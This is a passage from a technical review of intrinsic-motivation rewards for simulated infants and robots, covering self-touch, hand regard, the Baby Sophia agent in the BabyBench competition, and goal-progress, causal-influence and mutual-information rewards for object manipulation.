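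Many researchers think self-touch helps an infant build a body schema, a map that links the position of its limbs to what its skin feels. When its hand lands on its knee, the infant feels the posture of its arm, pressure on the palm and pressure on the knee at once. Many such contacts could teach it which arm posture reaches which place on its body. Gama and colleagues add that these signals depend much less on outside conditions than signals from objects do. A learner's error for its own skin would then start large and shrink quickly, as it does for the forearm in the four-option example.

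In an experiment by Rochat and Hespos that Mannella and colleagues cite, newborns turned their heads three times as often when someone else touched them near the mouth as when they touched themselves there. A news report in The Sector, *That's me in the mirror!*, describes a study in which infants recognised themselves in a mirror about two months earlier than usual if they touched their faces more often. Both findings fit the idea that infants have a body map, but neither shows that curiosity drives the touching. Gama and colleagues say it is still hard to tell spontaneous contact from intrinsically motivated exploration.

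### The rise and decline of hand-watching

Developmental psychologists call hand-watching "hand regard". The infant brings a hand into view and stares at it, often while turning it slowly. *Baby Sophia* (Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that hand regard appears around the second month, is most frequent in the third and declines by the fifth. BabyBench's *About* page, written for a competition on infant behaviour, puts the decline at about four months, when infants turn their attention to objects and learn to reach for them without looking at their hands.

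Watching its hand move lets an infant connect what it sees with what it feels in its arm. It could also help the infant learn to predict the results of its movements, as a world model does. Once the infant can reach for a toy without checking where its hand is, it learns less from watching the hand.

The decline matters because we would expect it of healthy self-stimulation. The behaviour takes up a lot of the infant's time while there is something to learn from it, then gives way to something else, though it doesn't have to vanish. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* documents an instance in a 25-week-old and recreates it on iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, whose view was mostly filled by the hand.

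We can't tell from the timing alone which reward, if any, an infant's brain uses. Rewards for novelty, prediction error or learning progress could all produce a decline. A constant reward for seeing a hand could too, if reaching for objects became more rewarding at about four months. BabyBench's organisers also suggest that genes might predetermine the course of self-touch. Researchers can at least use a simulated infant to test whether a particular reward can produce the rise and the decline.

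### MIMo and the BabyBench competition

Much of this work uses MIMo, the simulated infant introduced earlier. It has the dimensions of an average 18-month-old. Its designers built it from simple shapes, such as a sphere for the head and capsules for the limbs, so that a physics simulator can run it faster than real time. The version with mitten-like hands has 44 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. A version with five-fingered hands has 88 and runs more slowly. MIMo has a sense of balance, and its touch sensors are denser in the hands.

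A body modelled on an 18-month-old is an odd choice for studying a behaviour that peaks at three months, because arm length affects which parts of the body an infant can reach. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (2025) addresses this with a version of MIMo whose body and senses change with age.

The BabyBench competition was held at the 2025 International Conference on Development and Learning (ICDL) in Prague. Entrants had to get MIMo, a simulated infant, to learn to touch its own body and watch its own hands. According to BabyBench's *Prepare a submission*, the organisers deliberately left external rewards out of the simulated environments. The program therefore returned an empty reward after every action, and entrants had to supply any reward themselves. Under the rules in BabyBench's *FAQ*, they could change the environments only if they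 could justify the change on biological grounds.

BabyBench's *Competition guidelines* describe a score out of ten. Judges could give up to three points each for resemblance to real infants, achieving the behaviour and a plausible way of learning, and up to one point for computational efficiency. An entry needed at least one point in each of the first three categories to win.

A program also calculated a preliminary score as a guide. For self-touch, it used the fraction of body parts that each hand touched. For hand regard, it used the fraction of time steps in which each eye had a hand in view. Neither measure accounts for a decline in the behaviour, so an agent that always kept its hands in front of its eyes would get the highest preliminary score for hand regard, even though infants start to lose interest at about four months. The judges might have marked it down for resemblance, but they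 assessed resemblance from ten episodes of the trained agent, which are better suited to showing its final behaviour than how its interests changed during training. The organisers also collected logs of the whole training period, which could show a decline.

ICDL's *Awards and Challenges* lists Lucas Yang, Daniela Corbetta and Lorenzo Jamone as winners, and Magdalena Yordanova and Xiaoyi Wu as the other nominees. It doesn't give scores or describe the methods, so it doesn't help us compare rewards. Zarifis and colleagues published the full reward formulas for Baby Sophia, an agent that is not on the list.

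### Baby Sophia's reward for touching itself

Baby Sophia uses MIMo's body with 17,175 touch sensors. Learning from so many separate readings would be very slow, so Zarifis and colleagues grouped the sensors into 68 regions, 34 on each side of the body. The program averages the readings in each region and counts the region as touched if the average is above 0.1. The agent then receives rewards for several kinds of event:

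| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First touch of a region ever | 5 |
| First touch of a region in an episode | 1 |
| Further touches of that region in the episode | 0.5 × f(c) |
| First contact ever between a particular hand and a region | 10 |
| First such contact in an episode | 2 |
| Touching 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 different parts in an episode | 5 each time |
| Left and right hands touching nearly the same number of parts | 10 at the end of the episode |

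The reward for further touches contains a habituation term, a part of the reward that shrinks or turns negative as the same stimulus is repeated. Zarifis and colleagues call it "anti-boredom". If c is the count of touches to that region in the current episode,

f(c) = 2 / (1 + exp(0.5(c − 10))) − 1

The reward is 0.49 at the first touch (c = 1), 0.42 at the fifth, 0.12 at the ninth and zero at the tenth, so touches one to nine can add at most about 3.4 per region in an episode. The curve is symmetrical around the tenth touch, so touches 11 to 19 subtract exactly what the first nine added. Every touch after that subtracts almost 0.5. An agent that rubbed the same region 100 times would end up with about −40.

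An agent that understood this reward perfectly would never settle on one spot, because touching a new region gives it 3 at once (1 for the touch and 2 for the hand's contact), while touching the same place again gives it less than 0.5.

But like a count bonus, the reward fades whether or not the agent has learned anything. If we used f(c) in the four-option example, the arm's rewards for pressing its forearm and for pushing the block would fade after the same number of trials. After nine trials of each, the prediction error would be down to 0.13 for the forearm but still 0.83 for the block.

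The count also resets each episode. An agent that touches each of 30 regions once gets 90 from the second and fifth rows of the table, even if it has done the same thousands of times before. Only the one-off rewards of 5 and 10 depend on the agent's whole history. The habituation term therefore prevents the agent from rubbing one place endlessly, but the agent can still earn reward by touching the same regions every episode.

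Zarifis and colleagues don't specify whether c in the formula counts separate contacts or time steps. If it counts steps, a hand resting on the stomach would use up the reward in ten steps without moving. The touch reward depends only on how strongly a region's sensors respond, so unless the program filters out the floor, lying on it would count as touching, although the separate reward for contact requires a hand.

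### How much of its body the agent found

The agent trained for eight million steps, starting every episode in the same posture for the first half and with random joint angles for the second. Zarifis and colleagues then tested it in 100 episodes with random starting postures. It touched 32 of 34 body parts, 28 with the left hand and 30 with the right.

They also trained agents for eight million steps with only one kind of starting posture. An agent touched 26 parts when trained from the fixed posture and 24 when trained from random postures. This is reasonable evidence that the two-stage training helped, although they don't report how much the results varied between training runs.

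Zarifis and colleagues credit the habituation term and the novelty rewards with producing a natural, infant-like progression. Their experiments don't test this, because they never removed either one. They also give no figures for the order in which the agent found its body parts, so we can't check whether it went from head to foot as infants do.

### A hand that never leaves view

For hand regard, the agent first had to learn what its hands looked like. It moved at random for 10,000 steps while a program tracked coloured patches in the camera images. If a patch's movement correlated closely enough with the agent's joint positions, the program treated it as a hand and stored its colour and size, so no person had to label the hands.

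In the next stage, the agent received a reward that depended on how many times its two eyes detected a hand. With two hands and two eyes, the count n ranged from 0 to 4:

| Detections (n) | Reward for hands | After the fixed cost of 0.05 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.95 |

A further term depended on how much motion there was in the part of the image showing the hand. Zarifis and colleagues describe it as a signal of surprise, but it could add only 0.004 to the reward, because it was 0.05 times the motion, up to a motion of 0.08. Faster movement brought a penalty of up to 0.1. Keeping a hand in view and moving it gently therefore gave an almost constant reward.

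The agent trained with each arm alone for 175,000 steps, then with both for 1.5 million steps. In the final test, its left hand was visible to the left eye in 99.6% of steps and to the right eye in 98.5%. Its right hand was never visible to the left eye and was visible to the right eye in 4.4% of steps. The agent held its left hand in the middle of its view and waved it gently, while its right arm rested or made small movements out of sight.

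One hand seen by both eyes gives 0.45 per step, or 450 over a test episode of 1,000 steps, not counting the motion term. Two hands would give 1,950, so the agent was missing more than three quarters of the available reward. Zarifis and colleagues explain that its random variations in movement were too small for it to discover the better solution. That seems right, since the reward would have risen from 0.45 to 0.95 if just one eye had glimpsed the right hand.

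A better search might have brought the right hand into view, but the agent would then have had an even stronger reason to keep staring, because the reward does not shrink as the hands become familiar. Zarifis and colleagues write in their conclusion that anti-boredom rewards sustained the hand-tracking, but the only penalty in their formula for hand regard is a fixed 0.05 at every step. When episodes have the same length, this penalty lowers every behaviour's total reward equally, so it gives the agent no reason to look away.

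This is the clearest example in this literature of a simulated infant with a self-directed habit that its reward would never lead it to stop. It is harder to establish whether the habit was degenerate self-stimulation. The reward persists, but Zarifis and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent was still learning from the sight of its hand. They also wanted it to watch its hands, so the only intended behaviour it clearly neglected was watching its right hand.

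A habituation term for each hand might have helped, because the unseen right hand would have become relatively more attractive as the left grew familiar. But habituation would have to be slow. If f(c) were applied to a count of time steps, the reward for watching a hand would disappear after ten steps of an episode, long before the agent could learn much from it.

### What curiosity contributed

Zarifis and colleagues conclude that purely curiosity-based signals, without outside supervision, can drive this kind of learning. That is defensible if "curiosity" means intrinsic reward in the broad sense, because the program calculated every reward from the agent's own sensations and the environment supplied none.

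But the designers chose in advance what the agent would find interesting. They divided the skin into regions, set targets for how many parts to touch, and added a bonus for using both hands equally. For hand regard, they directly rewarded the sight of a hand. These are not curiosity rewards under the stricter criterion from the start of the report, which requires interest to come from comparing information, regardless of what the information is about. Because the agent was rewarded for seeing its hands, the result can't explain why an infant would start looking at its own.

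The rewards for first touches are closer to curiosity, and they partly explain why the agent touches so much of its skin. An experimenter could measure their contribution by retraining the agent without the bonuses for targets and balance. Another experiment could reward MIMo for learning progress across all its senses, with no reward specific to hands or skin, and record whether hand-watching appeared and later declined.

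### Goals on a flat body

Mannella and colleagues tried a more general reward on a much simpler body. The body had a torso and two arms, each with three joints, and moved in a two-dimensional plane. Thirty touch sensors ran along it in a line. The agent had no vision, and there was nothing else in its environment.

The agent invented its own goals, which were touch sensations to reproduce. Learning went as follows:

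1. The arms move, partly at random, and a hand touches some part of the body. One network sorts the resulting changes in touch into up to 25 types, and each type can become a goal.
2. At the start of a trial, the agent selects a goal and tries to bring that sensation about again.
3. If it succeeds, it stores the posture that worked. The more reliable it becomes, the less random movement it adds.
4. A predictor estimates the probability of success for each goal. The program subtracts this estimate from the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and keeps a slowly changing average of the positive differences.
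5. The agent tends to choose goals for which this average is high.

This is an early application to the skin of a broader family of methods that choose goals by competence. The first success at a goal is a complete surprise and adds 1. Another success adds only 0.1 once the agent expects to succeed 90% of the time, and nothing once it has fully mastered the touch.

Mannella and colleagues ran 20 simulations of 8,000 trials each. In the run they present as representative, the goals came to cover the whole body, and the agent learned to reach every part with one hand or the other. The agent typically worked on one goal until it had mastered it, then moved to another. This persistence was necessary: when they removed the averaging, so that interest changed sharply with each result, the agent kept switching goals and never mastered them all.

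The order in which the agent learned postures depended on the shape of its body. It started with postures that were common in random movement and learned rarer ones later. It often touched its chest, because both hands could reach it, but rarely touched its shoulders, because they lay in the angle between chest and arm. Mannella and colleagues predict that infants will also reach easy targets such as the mouth and hips before harder ones such as the forehead and earlobes.

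The agent moved on from places it had mastered, but only to other places on its own body. Once it had mastered all of its goals, it chose among them at random. Mannella and colleagues explain that the goals no longer interested it but that it had to do something. They suggest that it would have been ready to explore other things if there had been any.

An observer would have thought this agent as preoccupied with its body at the end as at the beginning. But its reward had disappeared, so its behavior did not meet the working definition of degenerate self-stimulation. Baby Sophia, by contrast, was still receiving nearly its usual reward for seeing its left hand.

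The result may depend on the flat body's sensors having worked perfectly. Suppose one patch of skin registers only half of the touches. The predictor settles at about 0.5, so each registered touch adds 0.5 and each missed touch adds zero, because the program ignores negative differences. The average for that patch stays at 0.25 while the average for every mastered patch falls to zero, so the agent would spend more and more of its time on the faulty patch. Learning-progress rewards have the same weakness when the program replaces negative progress with zero.

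### A humanoid reaching for its own skin

The flat body leaves out most of the difficulty of real self-touch. *Active exploration for body model learning through self-touch* (Gama, Shcherban and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot, with artificial skin on its torso and head. The robot touched itself with a finger-like rod on its right wrist, moving five arm joints and, when touching its head, two neck joints as well. The torso had 25 touch sensors and the head 24 in one version, and 250 and 240 in the other.

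Most arm movements end in empty air, where a robot learns nothing about its skin. To address this, the researchers compared motor babbling, in which the robot picks a posture, with goal babbling, in which it picks a place on its skin, recalls the posture that previously produced the touch nearest to it, and tries a slight variation.

The robot could pick its goals at random or by interest. To pick by interest, the program divided the skin into a grid of cells. It measured how quickly the distance between the intended and the actual touch was changing in each cell and chose cells with rapid changes more often. The robot learned from 1,000 movements with each strategy, in ten separate trials.

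Goal babbling worked better than random motor babbling, which produced almost no touches on the torso with the coarse skin. With random goals, the robot could correctly reach about half of the coarse skin's torso sensors, and it could reach somewhat more when it chose goals by interest. The researchers found this advantage less clear-cut than in earlier work on reaching for points in space. One reason was that no error could be recorded when the finger missed the skin altogether, so a strategy could seem accurate because its worst attempts weren't counted.

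The 2021 study added more strategies and a different way of measuring distances on the skin. The table lists the strategies for the torso, sorted from most to fewest touches in the first 1,000 movements. Its last column gives the share of movements the program discarded because a joint ended up too far from its commanded angle, usually as a result of the arm running into the body.

| Strategy | How the robot chose a movement | Discarded |
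|---|---|---|
| Goals by interest, from a fixed starting posture, or without returning to it | A place on the skin where accuracy was changing | 18.6%, or 17.7% without returning |
| Continuous paths | A series of nearby places leading across the skin | 2.4% |
| Random goals | Any place on the skin | 25.8% |
| Postures by interest | A posture whose result was becoming more or less predictable | 6.0% |
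| Random postures | Any posture | 0.3% |

Choosing goals at random gave the lowest average error on the torso, though choosing them by interest came close and produced more touches. The evidence is therefore stronger for aiming at places on the skin than for choosing those places by interest.

The continuous paths were based on the observation that infants often slide a hand along the body without lifting it. With 15,000 movements instead of 1,000, the method produced about 4,800 touches on the torso but left many places unreached. On the head, it learned to reach mainly the upper right. Gama and colleagues attribute the unreached places to gaps between the robot's patches of skin, where a sliding finger loses contact and the robot can't tell which way to go.

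They also found that the robot learned better when it aimed slightly inside its own body. When commanded to stop exactly at the surface, the finger often brushed the skin too lightly for the sensors to detect, so a command to go further helped by pressing it against the skin. In five trials, storing the commanded posture instead of the posture the arm reached raised the number of touches from about 400 to just over 600 per 1,000 movements. Gama and colleagues kept to simulation because long exploration would damage a physical robot.

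### Whether the robot moved on

In theory, a robot that chooses goals by interest should leave a place it has mastered, because its accuracy there stops changing. The two studies don't establish that this happened, because their maps combine the goals from a whole run. A place the robot tried 50 times early on and never again looks the same as one it tried 50 times over the whole run.

The formula defines interest as the absolute rate of change, so it has the same weakness as absolute learning progress. A place where the finger lands a little differently each time could stay interesting indefinitely.

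Something like this may have happened on the head. When the robot didn't return to its starting posture between movements, it selected more goals in the middle of its face, where it had no sensors and so could never hit a goal exactly. If it touched a different neighbouring sensor each time, the varying error would have kept the interest high, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

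Sensor faults would cause further trouble. In the earlier study, Gama and colleagues warn that if the skin signalled a touch that didn't happen, a "phantom" activation, the robot would store it with its posture at the time. The robot would later recall that posture when trying to reach that spot on its skin. It would miss, and the misses could register as a change in accuracy.

Like the flat body, the robot had nothing to explore except itself. None of these studies therefore tests the infant's transition from exploring its own body to exploring the objects around it, which is the transition that makes the decline of hand regard informative.

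### Recording who touched whom

Testing that transition requires a record of what the skin is touching, which is hard to get from real infants. People have to mark each contact on video by hand and can't see the infant's back, so samples are small. In *Patterns of spontaneous self-touch and active exploration*, Khoury, Marusic and colleagues followed four infants from two to seven months of age, with weekly sessions of about seven minutes.

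A simulator can estimate what a video doesn't show. The motion-retargeting study described at the beginning used just under two minutes of film of a six-month-old. After the researchers scaled MIMo to the infant, who was about 66 centimetres long, the tracked points on MIMo's body were on average 4.6 millimetres from the infant's. The replay can estimate self-touch and how often the infant's hands were in its field of view. Researchers could use these estimates as a standard for an agent such as Baby Sophia.

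*Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (Vaculinova and Hoffmann, 2026) adds a simulated adult who holds MIMo. The adult replays the recorded movements of an actor who held, rocked and stroked a newborn-sized doll. The program labels every contact as coming from the infant, the caregiver or the surroundings, and assigns it to one of 50 skin regions. It can calculate touches per minute for each source, and researchers can use the logs to study how long contacts last and their order.

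To check the simulated touches, the researchers covered the actor's upper body in paint, had her hold the doll in three poses, and compared the marks with the simulation. The simulation detected most of the touched areas but missed contact with the head, partly because MIMo's head is a plain sphere.

The simulated infant was limp, so it touched itself only when the caregiver's movements pressed its limbs against its body. Its hands made contact at a rate broadly similar to that of real infants, but the touches were concentrated in places that are compressed when an infant is held. Vaculinova and Hoffmann attribute the difference to real infants' active exploration. Counting contacts can therefore be a misleading measure of self-exploration, because a body with no curiosity can produce a realistic number of them.

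With an active agent in the same simulator, an experimenter could use the labels to plot the reward from each source over training, as suggested earlier for robot hands. The labels would also show whether a reward like Baby Sophia's came from the hands or the floor. *BabyBench* (López, Marcel and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider platform with more than 30 behaviours and over 1,000 environments, so the agent could also have things other than its own body to interact with.

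Another test would be to let a curious agent master a small body and then enlarge it. If the agent's self-touch follows what it has left to learn, it should increase after the change and then decline again. Size alone can change where a body is touched. When Vaculinova and Hoffmann replayed the same caregiver movements with a newborn's body and a two-month-old's, the larger infant had more contact on its torso and, in several holds, less on its legs.

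## Rewards tied to goals and to effects on objects

Baby Sophia kept looking at its left hand because its designers had rewarded the sight of a hand. A designer can instead reward a robot for getting better at goals it sets itself, or for affecting objects other than itself. Neither approach rewards the robot merely for registering a familiar touch on its skin.

A goal can still concern the robot's own body. The flat-bodied agent from the previous section was rewarded for unexpected success at its goals, but every goal was a touch on its own skin. If its goals had also involved a block, it would still have had something to work on after mastering its body.

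### One round of goal exploration

A simulated arm used by Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, had two cubes on a table and four kinds of goal, which they call modules. It could move its gripper to a point, push a cube to a point on the table, place the cube at a point in space, or stack one cube on the other. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a module and then a random goal within it, such as a particular point on the table.
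2. The arm tries to reach the goal. In the pushing module, each step has a reward of −1 while the cube is more than 0.05 units from the target and 0 once it is closer.
3. About one attempt in ten is a self-test on a random module, without the random variations that the program normally adds to movements. The program records 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The arm's competence at a module is its success rate over the last 300 self-tests there. Its progress is the difference between this rate and the rate over the 300 before that.
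5. The program uses the absolute value of this progress, |LP|, to choose the next module.

The probability of choosing module i is

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / Σⱼ|LPⱼ|

where N is the number of modules and ε, the share of purely random choices, was 0.4.

The loop contains two rewards: one for reaching the goal, which trains the movements, and one for progress, which determines which goals the arm practises. A mastered touch still earns the goal reward whenever it is the goal, but it is chosen less and less often.

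We can give the arm in the four-option example three modules: touch a chosen point on its forearm, get a signal from the faulty sensor, and push the block to a chosen spot. If the arm makes progress only on the block module, it chooses that module 73% of the time and each of the other two 13% of the time. The touches on the forearm are still useful if they reveal that the arm has lost accuracy there.

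### A comparison of signals

Progress is not an obvious choice of signal. *Which is the best intrinsic motivation signal for learning multiple skills?* (Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli, 2013) compared 13 intrinsic signals and random choice, using a simulated arm with two joints and eight objects to reach. Two objects took fewer than 2,000 trials to learn to reach, two took more than 20,000, and the other four were out of reach.

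Each object had its own controller, which received a reward of 1 for touching that object. A selector decided which controller to train next, and only the selector received the intrinsic reward. The researchers measured how many trials the arm needed to reach an average success rate of 95% on the four reachable objects, with a limit of 400,000 trials. They ran the experiment 180 times for each signal.

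Twelve of the signals came from six predictors. One predicted the arm's next position, and the other five predicted whether the arm would reach the chosen object. The researchers tested two rewards for each predictor, one based on its error and the other on the fall in its error. If a success predictor gave the arm a probability P of reaching the object, the error reward was 1 − P when the arm reached it and 0 when it didn't.

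| What the predictor did | Reward for error | Reward for falling error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the arm's next position | 91% success at the end | Worst of the falling-error signals |
| Predicted success at every step (two versions) | Never averaged 95% | Much better than with error |
| Predicted success at every step, with temporal-difference learning (two versions) | Reached 95%, but not fastest | Slower than with error |
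| Predicted success once, from the choice of object alone | Reached 95% after about 130,000 trials, the fastest | Fastest of the falling-error signals, but slower than with error |

Temporal-difference learning adjusts each prediction towards the one that follows it. The thirteenth signal used the controller's own temporal-difference error and did about as well as most of the signals that rewarded a fall in error. Choosing at random ended at 93%, slightly higher than rewarding errors in predicting the arm's position.

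Santucci and colleagues explain the ranking by how closely each signal followed the arm's actual skill. The predictor of arm positions could make errors on the way to any object, including one out of reach, so the selector chose almost at random. Two of the success predictors learned too slowly, so the arm kept practising easy objects it had already mastered. The versions with temporal-difference learning learned too quickly and predicted success before the arm was reliable. The best predictor received only the selector's choice of object as input, so it could not predict success until the arm succeeded regularly.

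The winning signal therefore rewarded errors in predicting success at a goal, not improvement in those predictions. Once the predictor has learned the probability p that an attempt succeeds, the average reward is p(1 − p). This is zero for impossible goals, such as an object the arm never reaches, and also for an object it always reaches.

A goal that succeeds by chance half the time, such as getting a signal from the faulty sensor, keeps producing reward forever, as a faulty patch of skin would for the flat-bodied agent. The experiment by Santucci and colleagues had no such goal. They mention randomness as a reason to reward decreases in error instead, but this reward was noisier and weaker in their experiment, where it wasn't needed.

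### Goals that the robot cannot control

Colas and colleagues added impossible goals to their environment. In these extra modules, the arm had to push cubes that moved at random and were out of its reach. They tested the arm with zero, four or seven of these modules alongside its four achievable ones.

The paper doesn't report what share of its attempts the arm spent on the distractors, but the selection formula sets a minimum. The table assumes the measured progress on every distractor is exactly zero.

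| Distracting modules | Share of attempts with random choice | Minimum share with progress-based choice | Minimum including self-tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| 7 | 64% | 25% | 29% |

The true share was probably a little higher, because a cube that drifts onto its target by itself could count as a success. Distractors slowed learning under both methods, and choosing goals by progress had a larger advantage when there were more distractors. Lowering ε would save attempts, but the arm would take longer to detect that a neglected goal had become achievable.

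The same method helped when a sensor changed. After 237,500 episodes, Colas and colleagues shifted the perceived position of one cube, which made the arm fail at pushing it. The arm that chose by progress regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for random choice. It returned to the affected module because it chose by the absolute value of progress, so a loss of skill counted the same as a gain. A robot whose arm had grown could return to exploring its own body for the same reason.

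The absolute value also makes the method vulnerable to chance. In *Control What You Can*, Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues (2019) tested a related method on an agent that was a ball, which moved around a walled arena by applying force to itself. The arena contained a tool that the agent could pick up, a heavy object that it could move only with the tool, an object that moved randomly whatever the agent did, and a "50% object" that did not respond to the agent in half of the trials.

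The agent's tasks were to bring itself or one of the four objects to a random target. With perfect skill, it would succeed every time at three tasks, half the time with the 50% object, and never with the random one, for an average of 70%. After about ten million steps, it could control everything controllable. Agents rewarded for prediction error or surprise learned only to move themselves.

Blaes and colleagues plot the share of time the agent spent on each task but don't give percentages in the text. The agent first chose tasks evenly, then spent most of its time learning to move itself. Next it worked on the tool and the 50% object, and after about 3.5 million steps it turned to the heavy object. Once it had mastered everything it could, it spent most of its time on the 50% object.

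After each attempt, the program calculates the success rate over the last ten attempts and rewards the agent by the absolute change in that rate. Each new result replaces the one from ten attempts earlier, so the rate changes by 0.1 if the two differ and otherwise stays the same. If attempts on an object succeed at random 50% of the time, the two results differ half of the time, and the average reward is 0.05. A task that always succeeds or always fails gives 0. The program therefore keeps rewarding the agent for the random object as if it were a half-learned skill.

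This qualifies the paper's claim that the agent doesn't try disproportionately often to improve at tasks it can't fully solve. Returning to the 50% object did little harm in an arena where the agent had nothing left to master. In a robot's body, a loose contact or an unreliable patch of skin could act as the 50% object, and the robot might keep returning to it without noticing slower progress elsewhere. Averaging over more attempts would help. With two windows of 300 results, as in CURIOUS, the average false progress is about 0.03 on a scale where full mastery is 1, and it builds up over 300 self-tests instead of one attempt.

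Blaes and colleagues also used surprise, but mainly to find goals worth practising. When the agent accidentally bumped into the tool, the tool moved and caused an unusually large prediction error. The program treated this error as a hint that the tool might be controllable and that the agent should start practising from the same place. Without these hints, the agent learned only to move itself. An object that always moves at random should rarely trigger a hint, because the program compares each change in error with the usual changes for that object.

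### Measuring influence on an object

Designers can also reward effects on objects without giving the robot any goals. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, reward a robot for being in a situation where its next action could make a difference to a chosen object:

C(s) = I(S′; A | S = s) = Eₐ[KL(p(s′ | s, a) ‖ p(s′ | s))]

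Here s is the present situation, a is an action, and s′ is the object's next state. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first is the distribution of s′ if we know the action, and the second is the distribution of s′ if we know only that the action was random. Eₐ is the average over random actions. If the two distributions are always the same, the robot has no influence on the object and the reward is zero.

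For the arm in the four-option example, the reward is 2 bits if four equally likely movements push the block to four different positions. If only one of eight movements would reach the block, the reward is 0.54 bits. If the hand is too far away for any movement to reach the block, the reward is 0, so the arm gets no reward for waving in empty air. It also gets no reward for pressing the forearm, however many sensations that produces, unless the block is within reach.

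This resembles empowerment, but it measures influence on only one object over one step, and it assumes random actions instead of searching for the most informative ones.

A neural network learns to predict the object's next position, and the program compares the network's predictions for 64 random actions. In a simulated task with a gripper and an object, this method identified when the gripper could influence the object with an average precision of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A score based on contact alone reached 0.77, and one based on uncertainty about the object's next position reached 0.73. The comparison is approximate because the researchers estimated the correct answers from how far the gripper could move in one step.

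When influence was its only reward, the robot learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. With influence as a bonus on top of the task reward, the robot reached a 60% success rate four times faster than with hindsight replay alone. The bonus also worked better than VIME and model disagreement, though model disagreement came closer to matching it.

Holding the object prepares the robot well for other tasks, but the reward for it doesn't fade. Seitzer and colleagues stress that the measure applies to situations, not to individual actions. A robot that could move the block gets the reward even if it moves its hand away at that step. It can keep earning the reward by hovering beside the block or holding it still, long after it has learned what the block does.

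### Movement that the hand and object share

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control*, reward a relationship between two states instead of the effect of an action. If G is the position of the robot's gripper and O is the position of the object, the reward is their mutual information. An earlier version of the work, *Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2020), writes it as a difference:

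r = I(O; G) = H(O) − H(O | G)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the object's position, and H(O | G) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the gripper's position. If the object stays still while the empty gripper moves, both terms are zero. If the object moves independently of the gripper, the terms are equal and cancel. If the gripper carries the object, H(O) is large and H(O | G) is close to zero, so the reward is high.

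The program estimates this with a network that learns to distinguish pairs of positions that occurred together from shuffled pairs. It calculates the reward for a movement from two successive steps. Suppose the hand moves and the block doesn't. Swapping the two hand positions then produces the same two pairs, so the network can't distinguish them and the reward is zero. The reward is also zero if the hand and the block both stay still.

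The robot's rewards were nearly zero when its gripper wasn't touching the cube or was holding it still, and they peaked when the gripper quickly picked it up. With no task reward, robots learned to push, slide and pick up objects. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues also trained a robot with a reward for bringing its gripper close to an object. The robot did so but barely touched the object.

They then combined their mutual information reward with the task reward and DISCERN, a method that rewards an agent for reaching recognisable goals. The success rate for pushing was 95%, compared with 21% without the mutual information reward. For picking up and placing an object, it was 49% with the reward and 4% without it.

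This reward discourages motionless holding but might encourage trembling. If a gripper holds a block and moves it back and forth between two neighbouring points, spending equal time at each, the mutual information is 1 bit, the same as if the points were at opposite ends of the table. In practice, the network would probably detect large, fast movements more easily, so the robot might shake the block vigorously. The reward would not fade as either movement became familiar. Zhao and colleagues didn't test how long their robots repeated a movement.

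Mutual information also doesn't distinguish between causing a movement and following one. A robot that moved its hand in step with a rolling ball would get a high reward even if it never touched the ball. The causal measure avoids this because it is based on the effects that random actions would have.

The table shows what the ideal formulas give for different behaviours, if the block is the only object that counts.

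| Behaviour | Causal influence | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Wave an empty hand far from the block | 0 | 0 |
| Press own forearm far from the block | 0 | 0 |
| Rest a hand beside the block | Positive | 0 |
| Hold the block still | Positive | 0 |
| Shake the block | Positive | Positive |
| Follow a moving block that is out of reach | 0 | Positive |

Holding or shaking a block forever can be as unproductive as self-stimulation, though it doesn't count as self-stimulation here because it depends on an object outside the robot. A designer could use one of these rewards to bring the hand to the block, then use the robot's progress at goals involving the block to determine when the hand leaves it.

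### Deciding what counts as the body

Both rewards require someone to separate the robot from its surroundings. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is easy for a machine because its designer knows which numbers describe the gripper and which describe the object. It is harder when the robot sees only camera images, or when the boundary moves. A held tool behaves much like part of the arm, and a loose cable is part of the robot but swings like an object.

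Self-stimulation can return if a robot's program wrongly lists part of its body as an object. If a two-armed robot's left arm were listed this way, the robot could earn either reward by gripping that arm with its right one, and clapping would count as successful manipulation.

The goal-based methods have a similar requirement. Colas and colleagues defined the modules by hand, and Blaes and colleagues specified which coordinates belonged to each task, although their agent had to find out which ones it could control. Colas and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work in which a neural network learned separate goal dimensions from experience. A learned division would reduce the designer's work, but it could also turn a flickering pixel or a noisy joint into a goal.

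A robot could use the influence measure to identify its own body by calculating its influence on each part of its observations in many situations. Its joints should respond to its actions in almost all of them, whereas a block responds only when a hand is near. The robot would still need a list of separate parts to test, which Seitzer and colleagues also had to assume. This method would probably classify the loose contact in the wrist as part of the body, since bending the wrist affects the contact wherever the robot is.

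### Body first, or everything at once?

As with empowerment, excluding the body from the reward removes the robot's reason to learn about it. An arm rewarded only for influencing the block gets no reward until its gripper is close enough to affect it, and the robot may not know how to get there. Seitzer and colleagues recorded a set of random movements in which the gripper could influence the object in only 3.3% of steps.

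Their robot's program specified where the gripper should go, and a built-in controller worked out how to move the seven joints. This gave the robot an easier start than most bodies would. Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of arm. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a robot with dozens of joints and skin could skip learning about its body.

One solution is staging, in which the designer rewards exploration of the body first and of objects later. The robot can then learn the movements it needs before the reward depends on them. Staging also keeps objects from distracting the robot early on and puts a definite end to self-touch. Infants seem to follow a roughly similar order, although they start exploring toys while they are still exploring their bodies.

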